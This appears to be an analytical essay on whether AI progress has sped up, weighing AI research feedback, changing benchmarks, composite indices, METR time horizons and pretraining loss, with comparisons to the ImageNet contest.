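The composite index had already sped up in 2024, before AI was much use to researchers. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer merged stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code rather than only suggest it. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing research results, though they reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. People in METR's survey recalled that even in March 2025, AI had multiplied the value of their work by only about 1.3.

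Research feedback therefore can't explain the 2024 speedup. Reasoning models are a better explanation. As in 2012–2016, people found a new way to train networks, and progress became faster. The index's faster rise in 2024 is a poor reason to expect compounding growth, because AI did not cause it.

The objection also applies to part of the later speedup. The next table applies Kwa's square-root rule and then Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic's code output, as Kwa reports it.

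| Period | Code per person | Researchers' speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

These figures are rough because they treat every line of code as equally valuable, which makes them too high, and ignore help with other work, which makes them too low. But they suggest that AI had only a small effect when Anthropic's pace first rose in late 2025, and METR thinks other causes probably played a part then. AI's effect on model releases is also delayed, because a model released in one quarter reflects research from earlier quarters, when the available AI was weaker.

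Claude Mythos Preview falls in this early part. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the model's unusually large gains and called those gains "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company would not publish the details, so outsiders cannot check this claim. Some of the rise could also come from late adoption of large-scale reasoning training, which is nostalgebraist's explanation. Both would be one-time gains, and METR's comparison includes them in the faster rate.

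AI is therefore a plausible main cause of the pace since early 2026, though there is less than a year of data. The evidence that AI now speeds up research is fairly strong, because code output, METR's judgment and Anthropic's internal estimate all support this, but there is much weaker evidence that the speedup compounds.

### Whether the loop compounds

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. A higher index score brings more research labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort brings a higher score. METR's findings made him think the link from scores to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a rise in the score worth about two years of normal progress brought so much extra labour. He changed his mind less about the other two links.

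The findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. They are consistent with a milder view that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that compounding is now more likely but that the question "could still go either way". Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of compounding growth leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

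A rough calculation shows how close the loop may be to sustaining itself. When progress was steady, growth in staff and compute just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Kwa says that compute triples every year. If staff grew by half each year, which is only an assumption, Greenblatt's formula implies that research effort rose about 4.2-fold every two years. Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress in one. For the loop to compound without more staff or chips, AI would have had to multiply effort by more than 4.2 over that much progress, which would mean making researchers about 14 times as fast.

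Cotra's factor of ten for researchers multiplies effort by 3.5, and Kwa's factor of 2.5 multiplies it by 1.7, so both fall short. The calculation also overstates feedback, because it attributes all the gain in ability to better methods and none to larger training runs. But the next models may add more labour per point than the last ones did.

Even below the threshold, the effect could be very large. If staff and compute kept growing as before, methods would eventually improve at a steady rate, about 1.5 times the old one on Kwa's figure and more than eight times on Cotra's. Cotra inferred her figure from the doubling it would explain, so it is partly circular. Still, the comparison shows that a modest error in measuring researchers' speed can greatly change the forecast.

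With feedback of this strength, which is below the threshold, progress would still depend on the supply of chips. Halving the growth of staff and compute would eventually halve the rate of progress, much as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, which leaves feedback out.

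## Fixed contests then, changing sets of tests now

Every recent estimate of how fast AI is improving, including METR's for Anthropic, relies on tests that change as the models improve, unlike the nearly fixed ImageNet contest. A faster rise in scores could therefore come from changes in the tests as well as from better models.

A faulty test can still measure the pace of progress correctly. A fault that adds 5 points to every model's score, for example, does not change the slope of the trend. A fault distorts the measured pace only if its effect grows or shrinks over time.

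### One test with hidden answers

The ImageNet organisers gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 100,000 unlabelled ones for the test. Teams submitted their programs' predictions, and the organisers scored them against the secret labels. The thousand categories stayed the same from 2012. Outside the contest, researchers could submit predictions to a scoring server up to twice a week.

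The limit existed because a team can improve its score by trial and error without improving its program. If a team tests many nearly identical programs, a few will do slightly better by luck, and the team can report the highest score.

In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The organisers then found that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed about 48. They barred the company for a year.

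On 100,000 photographs, luck typically moves a 5% error rate by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made independent errors, the luckiest would beat the average by nearly 0.2 points, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. Versions of one program share most of their errors, so luck probably helped Baidu less than that. Baidu's breach could have changed who held the record, but it hardly affected the trend, because the winning error fell by more than 3 points between the 2014 and 2015 contests.

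Researchers had also spent years comparing networks on the same public validation photographs, and might have fitted their methods to them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran dozens of existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks ranked in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones.

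The newest networks did not lose the most accuracy on the new photographs, though they should have if researchers had merely fitted their networks to the old ones. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they used only photographs that human labellers readily agreed on.

Progress looks slower on the new photographs when measured in halvings of the error rate. An error rate that fell from 40% to 17% on the old photographs would have fallen from about 53% to 28% on the new ones, or 0.9 halvings instead of 1.2. But the slow progress before AlexNet would look slower in much the same way, so there would still be a speedup after 2012.

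### Tests that wear out

No single body runs today's tests. Companies often test their own models and publish the results. The questions and answers for many benchmarks are also on the internet, where companies collect training data, so a model can score well partly because it was trained on the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test no longer measured progress at the frontier. It had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 59% had faulty checks, many of which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the original solutions from memory.

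About 82 of the 500 problems had faulty checks, so a model that solved all the others without having seen the answers would score about 84%. The best models were already near 81%, so their scores were bound to level off even if their programming kept improving. Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores, so they could have exaggerated the earlier rise.

Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use for each answer. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include index scores for GPT-5 and o3 at their "high" reasoning setting, but METR measured both models' time horizons at "medium". Claude Opus 4.5 could write twice as much reasoning in the index's tests as in METR's. If testers allow more computing with each new model, scores rise faster than they would with a fixed amount per answer.

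Part of the speedup after 2012 also came from using more computing on each answer. AlexNet's team cut its error from 18.2% to 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks. GoogLeNet's developers went from about 10% to 6.7% by averaging seven networks, each run on 144 crops of every photograph.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from the software around models, such as Claude Code and Codex, which lets them work with files and run commands. METR did not test models inside these programs, so its time horizons may have missed part of the gain.

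Public scores also leave out unreleased models, which slightly raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

### Whether the scale bends the line

A composite index puts old and new tests on a single scale, which is meant to keep progress measurable once models score near the top of the old ones. The tests can show that one AI model is better than another, but how much better depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critical essay, argues that this makes any claim about a change of pace doubtful.

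One assumption is that an S-shaped curve converts scores into ability. On this curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%, though those steps are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. With a straight line instead, the last step would count for less than a third of the first. According to the essay, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits Epoch AI's data about as well.

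The choice of curve probably matters little to the overall trend, because one test's flat region overlaps with another's steep region. The essay also treats this as a minor problem. The scale affected AlexNet's apparent lead too, but anyone could convert those results between scales because they came from a single test.

A more serious objection is that the index can speed up because the mix of tests has changed. Models might, for example, improve steadily by 8 points a year at recalling knowledge and 16 at reasoning. At first, three-quarters of the benchmarks test knowledge, and the index rises by 10 points a year. Researchers then add new reasoning tests until these make up three-quarters of the total. The index now rises by 14 points a year, although models are improving no faster at either skill.

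Something like this may have happened in 2024. When the first reasoning models appeared, researchers were producing many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same rise in ability produces a larger rise in score. Without the penalty on steep slopes in Epoch AI's method, the difference is about twofold.

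These figures allow a rough estimate of one possible error. Suppose the newer tests are twice as sharp as the older ones, but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as sharp. It would then overstate recent gains by a third relative to older ones. Correcting this would reduce the index's 2024 speedup from 1.85-fold to about 1.4-fold, before any correction for the shift towards reasoning.

### The same bend in time horizons

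METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, but according to the essay, this measure may have the same fault and so may not be independent support. About a quarter of the tasks in METR's older set were single steps that take a person seconds, and nearly all the rest were longer jobs. The trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and their further gains came from the long ones.

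Long tasks separate models more sharply because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to 67%. Even if reliability at each step improved at a constant pace, scores would rise faster once long tasks began to matter.

METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so a model's time horizon can fall even when it passes more tasks. In the essay, changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed lowered its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The measure is clearly sensitive to the mix of tasks.

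Other parts of METR's method seem sturdier. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how uncertainty about human working times affects the results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated that average as exact, though some tasks had few attempts or no successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

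The time horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too short or all too long by the typical difference between two people, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, that would move the whole line up or down by 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent pace, without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the slope without more data from METR. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would appear too short, because other people would have taken longer to finish them. METR would then understate the recent rise.

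### How well the speedup holds up

The essay calls the evidence for a false speedup "far from conclusive". Newer tests might separate models more sharply because they are better tests, and the index is designed to correct for that. They may also appear sharper because most of the models in the data are recent, and many of those models score near 100% on older tests or near zero on harder ones, where differences are hard to see.

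The pattern in 2024 also holds after accounting for how often companies release models. Frequent releases put more points on the recent part of a graph, which can make progress look faster. Epoch AI therefore analysed its data in four ways: using only models that set records, using only the main numbered releases from three large companies, using the best score available on each day, and drawing straight lines between records so that the number of releases no longer mattered. The main conclusions held in all four analyses.

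This check removes one source of error, but it doesn't resolve the objection to the scale, because all four versions use the same scores. The 7-point gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is more useful here, because the two models were released a month apart and a gradual change in the available tests can't explain it. Tests that favour reasoning could still exaggerate the gap.

WeirdML V2 fits the sceptical explanation, since it is a single benchmark and showed no speedup, though its early record is short. The recent solutions to famous mathematical problems count against that explanation, because they don't depend on any index and are hard to reconcile, at least in mathematics, with a speedup that appears only in an index.

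The 2024 speedup was probably real, but the near-doubling in the index may overstate it. An increase of about 40% would still be a speedup, but it would give a forecaster less reason to expect very rapid progress.

### How soon an index can detect a change

Epoch AI also simulated a doubling in the pace of progress to test how quickly its method would detect a new speedup. The method detected the change within two to three months. That is fast enough to be useful, since companies now release several major models a year.

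A similar test gave false alarms 38% of the time, however, so a single alarm is weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, someone who had thought a doubling 20% likely should raise that estimate only to about 40% after one alarm. This caution applies to the high scores of autumn 2026, but much less to the 2024 speedup, because models released in the two years since have stayed on or above the new trend line.

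Simulated benchmarks also follow whatever curve the researchers choose. They show that the method can detect a change in ability when the tests behave as assumed, but not that real tests behave that way.

### Pretraining loss as another yardstick

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems because it doesn't depend on a changing collection of exam questions. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. If it gave the actual next piece a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The average over *N* pieces is

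loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published the company's figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text, which came from its own code. This is closer to the ImageNet contest than most current measurements are, because the test stays the same and OpenAI keeps the text out of training.

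According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take about one at the new rate.

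The speedup in loss therefore came nearly two years after that in the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

This supports the idea that reasoning training caused the 2024 speedup. It also suggests that a second source of progress appeared in 2026, which could explain why gains from reinforcement learning have not slowed as expected.

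The factor of seven, however, is very sensitive to the earlier rate, which was close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the new rate would be only about four times as fast. The later line also covers less than a year. The record on the capabilities index has recently risen by at most 19 points a year, compared with 15 before, so gains in ability have sped up far less than the fall in loss.

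Changes in the measurement could also have affected the curve's shape. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Another worry is that newer models train on more code, so they might improve faster on OpenAI's code than on other text.

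Ivanov tested this last worry in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Losses on code, web text and other writing moved closely together, and which one he used made little difference to the main result. OpenAI's private models might still behave differently.

### What loss leaves out

Anthropic responded to Pachocki with its own curve, which runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than the others and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

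Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also gives reasons not to rely on it alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of his article, lists models with similar losses and very different scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
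| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models differ by 10 points. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

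Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress in general is not reflected in lower loss. Among models with the same loss, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

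It is also hard to know how much a given fall in loss matters. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.2, only about a fifth. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself listed the unknown floor as a limitation, along with the difficulty of comparing companies.

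Loss would become less reliable if companies agreed to limits based on it, as Pachocki proposes. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could use less obvious tricks to stay under a limit.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

METR's November 2026 update addressed one weakness of its older tests by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months on the original chart. That is about tenfold growth a year instead of eightfold, a small difference given the change in tasks.

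The new results still rely on a mix of measured and estimated task difficulty. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as ones METR "estimated" would take people far longer. Timing people on them takes a lot of work. Having three people each attempt twenty week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At the present pace, the time horizon would double three or four times in that time.

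The research abilities that Kinniment and colleagues track are hard to measure partly because people have to judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. Testers who leave out such work may overstate general progress, but if they include it, they have to rely on fewer and less consistent grades.

Of the features that could distort the measured pace, some push it mainly in one direction:

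| Feature of current measurement | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growing leakage of answers into training data | False speedup | Newer models have seen more of the answers |
| More frequent releases | False speedup | Recent models have more weight in a simple trend line |
| More tests of skills that companies train for | False speedup | The average shifts towards the fastest-improving skills |
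| Saturation and faulty checks | Hides a real speedup | Better models have little room to score higher |
| Testing without the best available software tools | Hides a real speedup | Scores omit gains from the programs around the model |
| More skilled people timed on harder tasks | Hides a real speedup | Long tasks appear shorter than they are |
| Leaving out unreleased models | Could do either | The gap between internal and public models can grow or shrink |
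| Computing allowed per answer | Could do either | Testers may raise the limit over time or hold it too low |
| Replacing old tests with new ones | Could do either | The new tests may separate models more or less sharply |
| The curve that converts scores into ability | Could do either | It can stretch or compress recent gains |
| Pretraining loss used alone | Could do either | It omits reinforcement learning, and changes in text or training data can bend the curve |
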